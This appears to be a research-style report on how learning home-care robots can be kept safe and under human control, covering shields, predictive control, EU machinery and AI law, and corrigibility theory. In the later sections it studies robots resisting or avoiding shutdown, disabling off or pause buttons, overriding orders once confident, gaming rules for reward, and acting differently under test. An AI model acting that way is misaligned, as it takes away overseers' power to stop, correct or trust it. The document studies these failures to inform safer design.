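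Kungurtsev and colleagues conclude that robots should learn inside a structure that people have defined, because statistical methods alone can never guarantee that a robot will avoid disaster. Better sampling and human supervision can make a disaster much less likely, they argue, but a guarantee has to come from outside the learned model, from physics and explicit rules. Conformal prediction has the same limit, since it guarantees a success rate but can't rule out a particular accident. They also want users and regulators to be able to read the robot's plan. If the plan is a list of named tasks, a therapist can check it and somebody can answer for it afterwards.

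### A readable planner and a constrained controller

The March 2026 version of their care robot puts a scheduler above the planner and the controller. People fix some aspects of each part, and learning adjusts others.

| Part | What it decides | What people fix | What learning adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | When each task happens in a 16-hour day | The list of tasks and which may interrupt others | Estimates of which timing the patient likes |
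| Planner | The steps of one task | The named actions and the goal | The expected cost and result of each action |
| Controller | Movements | Physical limits | How it trades off speed, effort and accuracy |

The planner uses plain facts, such as "the vegetables are chopped", and a model of each action. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that an action model gives the conditions under which a robot can take the action and the action's expected effects. Cooking soup, for example, might require chopped vegetables and a robot at the stove, and would produce hot soup. The planner searches for the most efficient chain of actions from the present facts to the goal. Anyone can read that chain, even if a learned policy carries out the steps.

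The controller turns each step into movement by a method called model predictive control. It looks a short way ahead and chooses the commands that minimise

V(xₙ) + Σ F(xₜ, uₜ)

subject to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and h(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0

Here xₜ is the robot's position and speed at moment t, and uₜ is the command it gives its motors. F is the penalty for each moment, V is the penalty for where the robot ends up, f is the physics that predicts the next state, and h contains the limits. If the robot must stay half a metre from the patient's feet, for example, h is 0.5 minus the distance in metres. The robot may accept a high penalty in F to gain something elsewhere, but it may not break a limit in h to do so. It carries out only the first command, then measures where it is and solves the problem again.

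### Making lunch

At midday the scheduler starts the lunch task, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that ends with a meal beside the patient. In the researchers' simulation, it can choose a sandwich (five actions, about 34 seconds), soup (eight actions, 55 seconds) or a full meal (nine actions, 82 seconds).

The planner compares these by scoring each on time, safety, battery use, distance from the patient, and the quality of the approach, which for meals includes presentation. Lower scores are better, and the planner adds them up after weighting them by what it has learned about the patient. Suppose a sandwich scores 0.3 for time and 0.8 for presentation, while a full meal scores 0.9 and 0.3. One simulated patient is in a hurry and has a weight of 0.50 on time and 0.10 on presentation. Leaving out the other three scores, the sandwich totals 0.23 and the full meal 0.48, so he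 gets the sandwich. Another patient has weights of 0.05 and 0.60. The sandwich then totals about 0.50 and the full meal about 0.23, so he gets the full meal.

If the planner chooses soup, the first step is to go to the pantry for ingredients, and the controller steers the robot there. To check whether the robot has arrived, the program converts its position into a score that is 1 at the pantry and falls towards 0 with distance. The planner treats a score of 0.7 or above as arrival. If an action leaves the robot somewhere unexpected, the program corrects the action model and the planner replans the remaining steps. A request for help with the toilet interrupts lunch, which resumes afterwards.

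After the meal, the patient rates it, and the program adjusts the weights to fit the ratings. In the full design, the robot can also read his expression, and a health expert can grade a recording. If he looked upset during one of the robot's actions, the planner may leave that action out next time.

Kungurtsev and colleagues tested the design in a simulated care centre with 15 locations, where the robot alternated between preparing meals and delivering medicine. They invented five patients with different priorities and did five runs of 40 tasks for each. In all 25 runs the program correctly identified what the patient cared about most. For four of the patients it also learned all the weights to within the chosen margin every time. It did worse with the patient who cared most about presentation, because the medicine deliveries revealed little about that priority. The paper reports both zero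 and two successes out of five for him. The robot completed 99% or 100% of its tasks, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

These are good results for learning tastes, but the patients were formulas that rated every task accurately, apart from a little random noise. Some protection also depended on taste. Safety was one of the five weights, and for the hurried patient the robot mostly used a nearer pharmacy on a more congested route. The initial settings also made the controller put less emphasis on keeping away from obstacles when the safety weight was low. The controller's limits still ruled out collisions, but any margin beyond them depended on the patient's apparent preferences. A family would need to know which protections are fixed limits and which depend on learned weights.

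### What the controller guarantees

Basic predictive control relies on an accurate model of the physics. For their safety argument, Kungurtsev and colleagues therefore use a robust form, which predicts a region containing every position the robot might reach and permits a movement only if the whole region respects the limits. If a wheel can slip by up to two centimetres at each step, the robot could be ten centimetres from its predicted position after five uncorrected steps. To stay 50 centimetres from the patient's feet, it has to aim for 60.

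A robot that works this way never breaks its limits, provided that:

1. real disturbances never exceed the worst case in the model
2. each short plan ends in a state from which the robot can stay safe, such as standing still away from the patient
3. learning leaves the safety limits alone, and any new estimate of the worst case still covers all the earlier data
4. the change from one policy to the next is also safe, which doesn't follow from each policy being safe by itself

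The robot can still experiment. Designers can add a random term to its cost function so that it tries unfamiliar movements, but every movement must satisfy the limits.

The guarantee covers only the physical limits, not whether the planner has chosen a sensible task. The simulation didn't test the guarantee, because the simulated controller used the basic form. Kungurtsev and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work, along with proofs that the whole system is stable and close to optimal.

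They also describe a softer arrangement, which blends the advice of a cautious controller with that of a learner:

action = β × cautious action + (1 − β) × learned action

The weight β starts close to one and falls as the learner gets better at handling a given situation. One of their examples is choosing a patient's drug dose. If the controller recommends 10 milligrams and the learner 14, a β of 0.9 gives 10.4 milligrams and a β of 0.2 gives 13.2. The controller's influence can eventually disappear, so it protects the patient mainly while the learner is inexperienced. A fixed limit would require adding a maximum dose that no value of β can change.

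### Shielding

Designers can add limits to an existing learning robot without rebuilding it. In shielding, a separate program called a shield checks each action the learner proposes and blocks any that would lead to a breach of a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives a method for building shields automatically. The method needs a simplified model of the robot's surroundings and a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that use words such as "always", "never" and "until".

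One rule for the care robot might be that its battery must never run out while the patient is leaning on it. Blocking the last action before the battery dies would be too late, because the robot and patient would already be halfway down the hall. The shield therefore works backwards from the situations that break the rule, marking those from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding a breach, until it finds no more. If a trip to the bathroom and back can use up to 8% of the battery, the shield blocks the trip when the charge is below 8%.

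A shield depends only on the learner's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way for policies of any size. In the 2017 experiments, shielded learners always did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. The main drawback is that somebody must supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when.

### Meaningful human control

A shield can enforce a limit while everyone in the house is asleep, which raises the question of whether people are still in control of the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that they can be. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful" control over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, both of them necessary:

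- **Tracking:** the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software stand between a person and the final effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and how its use may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

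Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. The paper gives the example of a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A care robot that lets exercise lapse after many refusals may fail in the same way. If it would have let the exercise lapse no matter how badly the patient needed it, it was tracking refusals rather than the therapist's reasons.

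Tracing allows responsibility to begin well before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a therapist who understands the robot and accepts responsibility for its care plan in March can be answerable for a lunch the robot makes in June.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The relevant reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's, and they can reach the robot through rules written long before it acts. Approval also isn't enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without really controlling it, and the same is true of a spouse who agrees to every prompt without the information to judge it.

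The tracing condition is hard to meet because the same person must both understand the robot and expect to answer for it. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers know that the robot often misjudges a patient's balance but assume that the family will watch for this. The patient's spouse accepts responsibility for the walks but believes that the robot judges balance well. Nobody then meets both requirements, so the robot is outside meaningful human control. Better training for the spouse could fix this. Changing the home can also help with tracking, since a locked medicine cabinet removes some situations in which the robot would need to weigh reasons.

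The account leaves open whose reasons count when the patient and the therapist disagree. It also allows a system to be under meaningful human control while serving a bad goal. A family that used the robot to keep a patient quiet for its own convenience could meet both conditions.

### What European law requires

Lawyers have not settled what meaningful human control demands. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the idea remains fairly vague and contested in law. European legislators have instead written more specific duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include many learning robots. Its main requirements for them are:

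- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
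- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand.

Most machines also need an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other protection. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess any safety component that relies on machine learning and whose behaviour evolves. The new requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. Until then, manufacturers follow a directive from 2006.

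A robot in a private home may fall outside these rules, because they exclude household appliances for domestic use that come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A manufacturer might plausibly call a robot that tidies the kitchen an appliance, but would find it harder to justify calling a robot that steadies a patient on his feet one.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements would not mean that a person had to approve each action a care robot takes.

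*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the relationship between the two laws in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has to write them. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to a care robot that counts as machinery. For other high-risk AI, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. So as of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor the new machinery requirements bind the maker of a care robot.

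### When the model is wrong

Every fixed limit depends on a description of the world, which may be wrong. A shield can block a second dose of tablets within four hours of the first, but if a spouse gave the first dose and nobody recorded it, the shield will let the robot give another.

Researchers have tried to set limits that account for uncertainty about the model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that most shields assume that designers know the probabilities of events that affect safety, which they seldom do. Their shield needs only a range for each probability and evaluates every policy under the worst case in that range. They prove that it allows exactly the policies that meet the safety threshold in the worst case.

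Suppose the chance of a fall on any walk must stay below one in 1,000. A run of 1,500 supervised walks without a fall shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance is below about one in 500, so the shield still blocks unsupervised walks. A run of 3,750 shows, with the same confidence, that the chance is below about one in 1,250, so the shield allows them. At ten walks a day, 3,750 walks take just over a year, and by then the patient's balance may have changed enough to make the early walks poor evidence.

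When the ranges come from sampling, the shield's guarantee is therefore statistical too, and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Robust predictive control has the same weakness if its worst case comes from data, because a patient who grabs the robot's arm as he falls may move in a way that no recording contains. The argument that fixed limits avoid the uncertainty of statistics is most convincing for limits that depend on the machine alone. Engineers can know a motor well enough to cap its force, and the cap holds whatever the patient does. Limits that depend on the patient's behaviour need evidence about him and wide margins for error, because engineers can't know him as well as they know a motor.

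### Safe movements and harmful plans

A robot can also respect every physical limit and still care for someone badly. In the lunch simulation, the robot overwhelmingly made sandwiches for the hurried patient. Nutrition wasn't among the five costs, so the program had no reason to vary his diet. EU law defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and a lawyer might argue that months without exercise qualify. But a robot that lets exercise lapse because it stops asking about it hasn't moved anywhere it shouldn't or taken on a task outside its list.

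Designers can write rules about strategy as well as movement. A rule might require the robot to offer exercise by 6:00 p.m. on at least five days in every seven. If the robot had not made a required offer by 5:55, the shield would block every other action until it did. Rules like this can conflict, for example when the patient needs the toilet at 5:55, so designers have to rank them. Kungurtsev and colleagues do this by letting toilet help interrupt any other task.

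The robot will still look for the highest reward that the rules allow. If it loses a point for each refusal, it may learn to offer exercise when the patient is dozing in his chair and won't answer. If the designers add a rule that he must be awake, it might learn to ask during his favourite programme, when he doesn't listen. MONA is meant to remove the reward for long schemes, but a shield leaves the robot's incentives unchanged and blocks only the routes that somebody thought of. This is less of a problem when the limits cover a short list of clear dangers, such as double doses, than when they are meant to ensure something as broad as good care.

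Like the therapist's old ratings, a rule may become harmful as the patient changes. If his balance failed, a robot that still had to offer standing exercises would put him at risk of falling. Because the limit is fixed, the robot must not be able to drop the rule by itself, so a person has to notice the problem and change the rule. Designers could give each rule an expiry date to force a review, but the robot would then have to stop offering exercise whenever the review was late.

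## Whether a robot still defers once it has learned a great deal

After a year in the home, a learning robot might notice that a rule has become harmful before any person does. It could report the problem and wait, or act on its own judgement where the rules allow it. One view is that a robot should stay unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to wait because people know something it doesn't. That gap narrows as the robot learns, so it may lose its reason to wait.

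In the breakfast example, the robot's exercise schedule was worth +5 if the couple would welcome it and −8 if they would not, and the robot put the probability of a welcome at 0.7. Asking was better than acting as long as the spouse answered wrongly less than about 41% of the time. Suppose that after months of watching the couple, the robot puts the probability at 0.95. Acting is now worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 8 = 4.35. Asking a spouse who errs with probability e is worth

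0.95 × 5 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 8 × e = 4.75 − 5.15e

so asking is better only while e is below about 8%.

| Robot's confidence in the schedule | Value of acting at once | Highest error rate at which asking still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.10 | 41% |
| 90% | 3.70 | 15% |
| 95% | 4.35 | 8% |
| 99% | 4.87 | 1.6% |

If the spouse errs one time in ten, the robot keeps asking until its confidence passes about 93.5% and then stops, even though the spouse's judgement has not worsened.

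Some mistakes erode deference much faster than others. From the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues, it follows that the robot does better to act than to ask when

P(good) × P(refusal if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(refusal if bad) × average loss

The left side is the loss from mistaken refusals, and the right side is the loss that justified refusals prevent. At 95% confidence, a spouse who catches half of the bad schedules keeps their say only if they turn down fewer than about 4% of the good ones. A spouse who never turned down a good schedule would keep their say however confident the robot became. People who often refuse therefore lose their influence first, which is worrying for a patient who takes part in decisions mainly by refusing.

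If the robot's 95% confidence is accurate, the couple are slightly better off when it stops asking a spouse who is wrong 10% of the time. The danger is that the robot may be confident and wrong.

### Learning from orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that has to learn what a person wants from that person's orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters. The reward is a weighted sum of those features:

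R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

For a walk, φ₁ might be its length and φ₂ its steepness. The weights θ describe how much the person likes or dislikes each. The person is more likely to give better orders but sometimes gives poor ones. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(R/β), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, an order worth two points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

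The researchers measured obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. They also defined the autonomy advantage, which is the average extra reward from the robot's choice compared with the ordered action:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any robot that improves on its orders must sometimes disobey them. The optimal robot averages over everything the person might want, given all the orders so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Milli and colleagues prove that its advantage is never negative, and that it is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational, meaning that they always give the best order. If the person never errs, the robot can rule out any weights under which one of the orders so far, including the latest, was not the best action. The latest order is therefore best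 under all the remaining weights, so the robot has no reason to disobey it. If the person does err, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise the errors.

In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, and β was 2. The researchers drew the weights and features at random. As the robot learned, its advantage rose towards the maximum and its obedience fell, until it followed an order only when that was the best available action. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative.

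This is a reasonable case against blind obedience. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The care robot has a similar reason to question an order for a second dose of tablets. But the simulations leave out much that matters for long-term strategy. Each step is independent of the one before, so a wrong refusal affects only that step, whereas a robot that wrongly overrides a therapist's plan for three months could leave a patient unable to stand.

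A simpler robot is safer to build than the optimal one. Milli and colleagues compared the optimal robot with one that adopts whichever weights make the person's past orders most probable. This simpler robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best, while the optimal robot may not. It also behaves the same if its designers misjudge how often the person errs, because that mistake scales every weight equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The same mistake can change the optimal robot's behaviour.

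### What a missing feature does

Suppose a robot knows only the length and steepness of each walk. It can offer the patient a short flat walk, a long steep one, or one halfway between them in both respects. No set of weights on length and steepness makes the middle walk better than both of the others. If the spouse orders the middle walk because it passes a friend's house, the robot can only treat the order as a mistake.

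Milli and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. A robot whose model lacked some of the features that people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with exactly the right features, and it still did better than it would have by always following orders. Extra features give a robot more ways to explain an order, so it is less likely to conclude that the person has made a mistake. Designers who are unsure what matters to a family therefore have good reason to include extra features.

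The robot also checks its own model. It obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and works out for each one whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. A robot with a sound model almost always would have, so if it often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it keeps obeying. In simulation, this check improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

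### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that uncertainty can't keep a capable machine under control for long. Their name for the difficulty is the problem of fully updated deference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, put the argument to Russell's group at Berkeley. Its steps, applied to a robot, are roughly these:

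1. The robot lets people stop it because it expects them to know more than it does about what it should be doing.
2. It has reason to expect that only if people's behaviour depends on what they want.
3. If so, it can learn what they want by watching them.
4. Once it has learned all it can, a person's decision to stop it adds nothing, and it has no reason left to comply.
5. A robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, because it expects to do better later.

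A robot may have reason to disobey a shutdown order well before it has finished learning. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds and let the robot choose whether to obey such an order. The robot can take action a, worth −1 each time, or action b, worth +1. It proposes a, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for the rest of that round, and then propose b, which could earn up to 99 points. In this case, uncertainty gives the robot a reason to stay on, because it still has something to learn.

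Freedman and Gleave can fix this example by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". If the person chooses shutdown even when "wait" is available, the robot can infer that neither action is worth taking. This fix still depends on the person answering reliably, and people find it harder to judge a long plan than a single action. Asking about one small step at a time would help, but Freedman and Gleave point out that nobody wants a robot that asks permission for actions as minor as picking up a mug.

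The fourth step is the weakest for a robot in a home. It assumes that people's preferences are fixed and that the robot can finish learning them. The man who asked for a shoe reminder and later found it intrusive had changed his mind, so even a robot with a complete record of his earlier wishes would still have needed to listen to him. Designers can give the robot a legitimate reason to remain somewhat uncertain by modeling preferences as changeable. If the model treats them as fixed, the robot may mistake a change of mind for an error, and it will do so more confidently the longer it has observed the person.

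A defender of goal uncertainty might argue that a robot can stop deferring once it knows what its users want, because overruling a mistaken order would then serve them. Gleave accepts that this may be fine if the robot has learned their preferences perfectly, but describes an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that they can't admit to such plain tastes. The argument therefore depends on whether the possibilities the robot started with included the right answer. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that is unsure only which colour of paperclip people prefer, so it can defer on the colour and still fill the universe with paperclips. A care robot could likewise learn exactly which exercises a patient dislikes least without considering that he might want none.

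### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a single programming mistake can leave a robot with no reason to obey a stop order. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) To put the example in the home, suppose that the robot can lead the patient through seated exercises, worth 1, or try a new standing exercise. The standing exercise is worth

2 − 52θ

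where θ is 0 if it is safe for him and 1 if it would injure him. It is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Each value of θ is equally likely, and only the spouse knows which is true. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign for the minus sign. A faulty robot values the standing exercise at 2 if it is safe and 54 if it is dangerous, so it chooses that exercise whatever the spouse says.

The fault and the danger coincide in 5% of cases, which subtract 2.5 points from the average. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the spouse loses on average, however well they choose their orders. Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown command.

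| Shutdown arrangement | Behaviour of the faulty robot | Can the person come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the command | No |
| The program forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 points |
| Forced, but the robot can avoid places where the command works | Avoids them | No |
| Forced, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound robot | No, the result is 0 |
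| Forced, with shutdown worth as much as carrying on, and avoidance slightly costly | Accepts shutdown | Yes |
| The same, but avoidance slightly profitable | Avoids the command | No |

The last two rows differ only in whether the robot gains or loses a little by avoiding shutdown. Carey suggests it might gain if it could reuse the button's parts or computing power, so designers can't safely assume it would lose by avoiding shutdown.

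The theorem of Milli and colleagues assumes that the robot's beliefs about what people want follow correctly from the evidence, so it doesn't cover a faulty robot. Carey objects that people install a stop button for occasions when something else has gone wrong. If the button works only when the robot's starting beliefs, reward function and categories of action contain no serious mistake, it will fail in the situations it was installed for.

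### Wider models, self-checks and caution

Designers can reply that the faulty robot considered too few possibilities. Both of its values of θ favour the standing exercise, so no order could change its choice. Suppose it also gave a 1% chance to θ = −1, where its faulty formula gives 2 + 52 × (−1) = −50. If it assumes that people give a random order one time in 100 and the best order otherwise, a single order for seated exercise raises that chance from 1% to about 67%, and the robot obeys. Adding this third value would therefore have prevented the disaster in this example.

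Such a model helps only with errors it can represent. Carey thinks mistaken starting beliefs or a faulty discount rate can cause similar trouble, and points out that no machine can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. Strong starting beliefs are also hard to reverse. A robot that is 99% sure of the wrong goal needs evidence that is 99 times more likely under the right goal than under the wrong one to reach even odds. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, one deliberate signal could correct even that robot, but only if the robot assumed that the person chose moves very reliably.

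Self-checks have a similar limitation. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish two actions and gives both the same name. Suppose the patient has trouble swallowing, so the spouse always orders thickened water, but the robot has only one category, "water". It predicts every order correctly during its trial period and passes the test of its model. When it starts choosing for itself, it brings him ordinary water, which could make him choke. The test compares orders using the robot's own categories, so it can't detect a distinction that those categories omit.

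Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err towards obedience until their models are better. The breakfast example supports this. If the spouse is wrong one time in ten, a robot that is rightly 95% confident gains only about 0.12 points by not asking. If the robot is just as confident but has only a 70% chance of being right, it loses 1.81 points by not asking. Leaving aside the spouse's time, asking is better even if the chance that the robot's confidence is inflated in this way is only about 6%. Designers would rarely be able to rule out a chance that small after a few months in one home.

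Caution is harder to apply when an order is itself dangerous, such as an order to give a second dose. It makes sense to treat orders to act differently from orders to stop, because a robot that wrongly questions an order to fetch tablets causes a delay, while one that wrongly ignores an order to stop may injure someone. Designers could let the robot learn when to question orders to act, but prevent learning from changing its obedience to orders to stop. Stopping can also be harmful, for example when the robot is holding a patient halfway out of the bath, so the command would have to make the robot stop safely.

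Carey proposes something close to this, a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Engineers could check its small amount of code rigorously. The robot must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the robot's other programming is wrong. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds a related idea into the robot's goals, ranking deference first, keeping the off switch accessible second, and the reward for the task last. However confident the robot is about the exercise schedule, a stop order then takes priority, provided that the program recognises stop orders correctly.

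### Preserving people's power to choose

A robot could also leave choices to people for a reason other than uncertainty about their goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that a robot should protect and increase people's power, defined as their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The proposed robot never tries to learn which goals people have, so learning them can't remove its reason to leave decisions to people.

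The robot estimates C(g), the chance that a person would reach each possible goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham favour, a person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

A patient who can be sure of spending the afternoon in any of four ways has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1 and his power would be 0 bits. The robot combines the power of everyone it affects and gives the most weight to those with the least, with one setting determining how strongly it does so. With that setting at 2, no gain for three other people who start with one bit each could make up for the patient losing his only bit, so the spouse and the therapist couldn't simply outvote him.

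Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several simple situations. In one, a person orders action A or B but makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving the order and when confirming it. If the confirmation doesn't match the order, they start again. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. If the error rate fell to 1%, it would obey at once. At the 10% error rate, the off-switch robot with 95% confidence would go ahead without asking.

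The robot would also make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. If it committed to staying with the patient until the spouse returned, for example, the spouse could arrange to go out on Tuesday. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person and a robot that can describe its entire policy. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that nobody could fully explain a complicated policy, so a real robot would have to choose which promises to make.

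Their results about shutdown are less reassuring. The robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It may also disable the pause button if people use it too often. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. If there is also an appreciable risk of destruction, the robot keeps the pause button working only when the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven. This limit is lower when the robot's help gives people more power. Learning would make the robot more helpful and so could still weaken people's control, even though the robot never becomes surer of what they want.

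Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down at any time, which should discourage it from letting people become too dependent on it. This might also help with Russell's worry about people losing the ability to manage their own affairs. So far these predictions come from small mathematical models, without experiments, and they depend on an accurate model of how people behave. The prediction about confirmation seems the most useful, because designers could adopt it without adopting the whole objective.

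### Practice in refusing dangerous orders

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation to test when robots should refuse orders. A user gives orders of uncertain risk, and the robot can obey, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. The simulation also tracks the user's trust. Kuzmenko and Shvai trained four kinds of robot on four types of user, including cautious and risk-seeking ones, then tested the robots on three new types of user under altered conditions. In the table, "harmful obedience" is the share of risky orders that the robot obeyed with harmful results.

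| Training method | Harmful obedience, familiar users | Harmful obedience, new users | Refusals per session, familiar → new | Trust, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 → 27.9 | 0.94 → 0.46 |
| With memory of earlier steps | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 → 25.5 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| With a block on actions that look unsafe | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 → 31.2 | 0.99 → 0.58 |
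| With a limit on total violations | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 → 30.1 | 0.97 → 0.46 |

A robot that always obeyed did harm on 70.2% of risky orders, and one that refused whenever its risk estimate passed a fixed threshold did harm on 25.8%. Training helped a great deal. With unsafe actions blocked, the rate was still 1.3% with familiar users and 8.3% with new ones, although Kuzmenko and Shvai say that blocking "eliminates" unsafe compliance. The robot has only a noisy estimate of the risk, so a block based on that estimate can let dangerous orders through. The measure leaves out risky orders that the robot obeyed without causing harm.

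With new users, the robots refused far more often and still did more harm. This fits the worry about wrong models, since what they had learned about one group of people transferred poorly to another. A care robot could face a similar change even with the same patient, as the illness advances.

Letting the robot ask clarifying questions and offer safer alternatives also reduced harmful obedience. When the researchers removed these options from the ordinary robot, the rate of harmful obedience among familiar users' robots rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. They also asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in short written scenarios. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 for robots that obeyed a dangerous request, 6.11 for those that refused with concern and 6.20 for those that refused and offered an alternative. Every request was clearly risky, so we can't tell from the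 ratings how people would react to a robot that questioned a reasonable order. The robots had also finished learning before the tests began, so the study didn't measure how deference changes with experience.

### Evidence from learning robots

To find out whether a robot still defers after learning a great deal, researchers would need to follow robots that keep learning in use and repeat the same tests as the robots gain experience. Stop orders are the easiest to test first. If a robot obeys 300 of them without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. At one test a day in a single home, this would take ten months, and the robot might change considerably in that time. Thirty similar homes could supply 300 tests in ten days, so researchers could repeat the exercise after one month, six months and a year. The orders should come at unpredictable moments during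 ordinary, low-risk tasks, because a capable robot might behave differently if it recognised a test.

For other orders, a falling rate of obedience could be good or bad. To find out which, therapists could judge the spouse's order and the robot's alternative in each dispute without knowing which was which. If the robot departed only from orders that the therapists thought mistaken, it would be improving in the way that Milli and colleagues predict. If it increasingly overrode sound orders as well, it would be growing more confident than its knowledge justified. Researchers could provoke this overconfidence in a harmless task by leaving out of the robot's model a feature such as the patient's reason for preferring one walk.

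Researchers could also ask volunteers to change a preference after either one or six months with the robot, then count how many corrections it needs before it adapts. If it needs more after six months, people are losing influence over its plans, even if it still obeys every order to stop.

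## Whether operators can judge a robot's plans and respond in time

A robot's obedience to stop orders protects people only if someone gives the order. All four views depend on a person noticing that something needs a decision, understanding it, and responding in time to change what happens.

### A danger only the robot can see

A person may misjudge a plan because the robot has seen more than they have. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse where a wheeled robot arm proposes a fast grasp of an item on a top shelf. The robot's cameras and force sensors have detected that a bracket under the shelf is giving way, which the operator on the floor can't see.

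| Outcome of the grasp | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item drops | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 80% | 0% |

If the shelf is sound, the grasp is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = 430 on average. If the shelf is failing, it is worth −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of failure, so she expects

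0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and lets the robot go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance of failure above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%.

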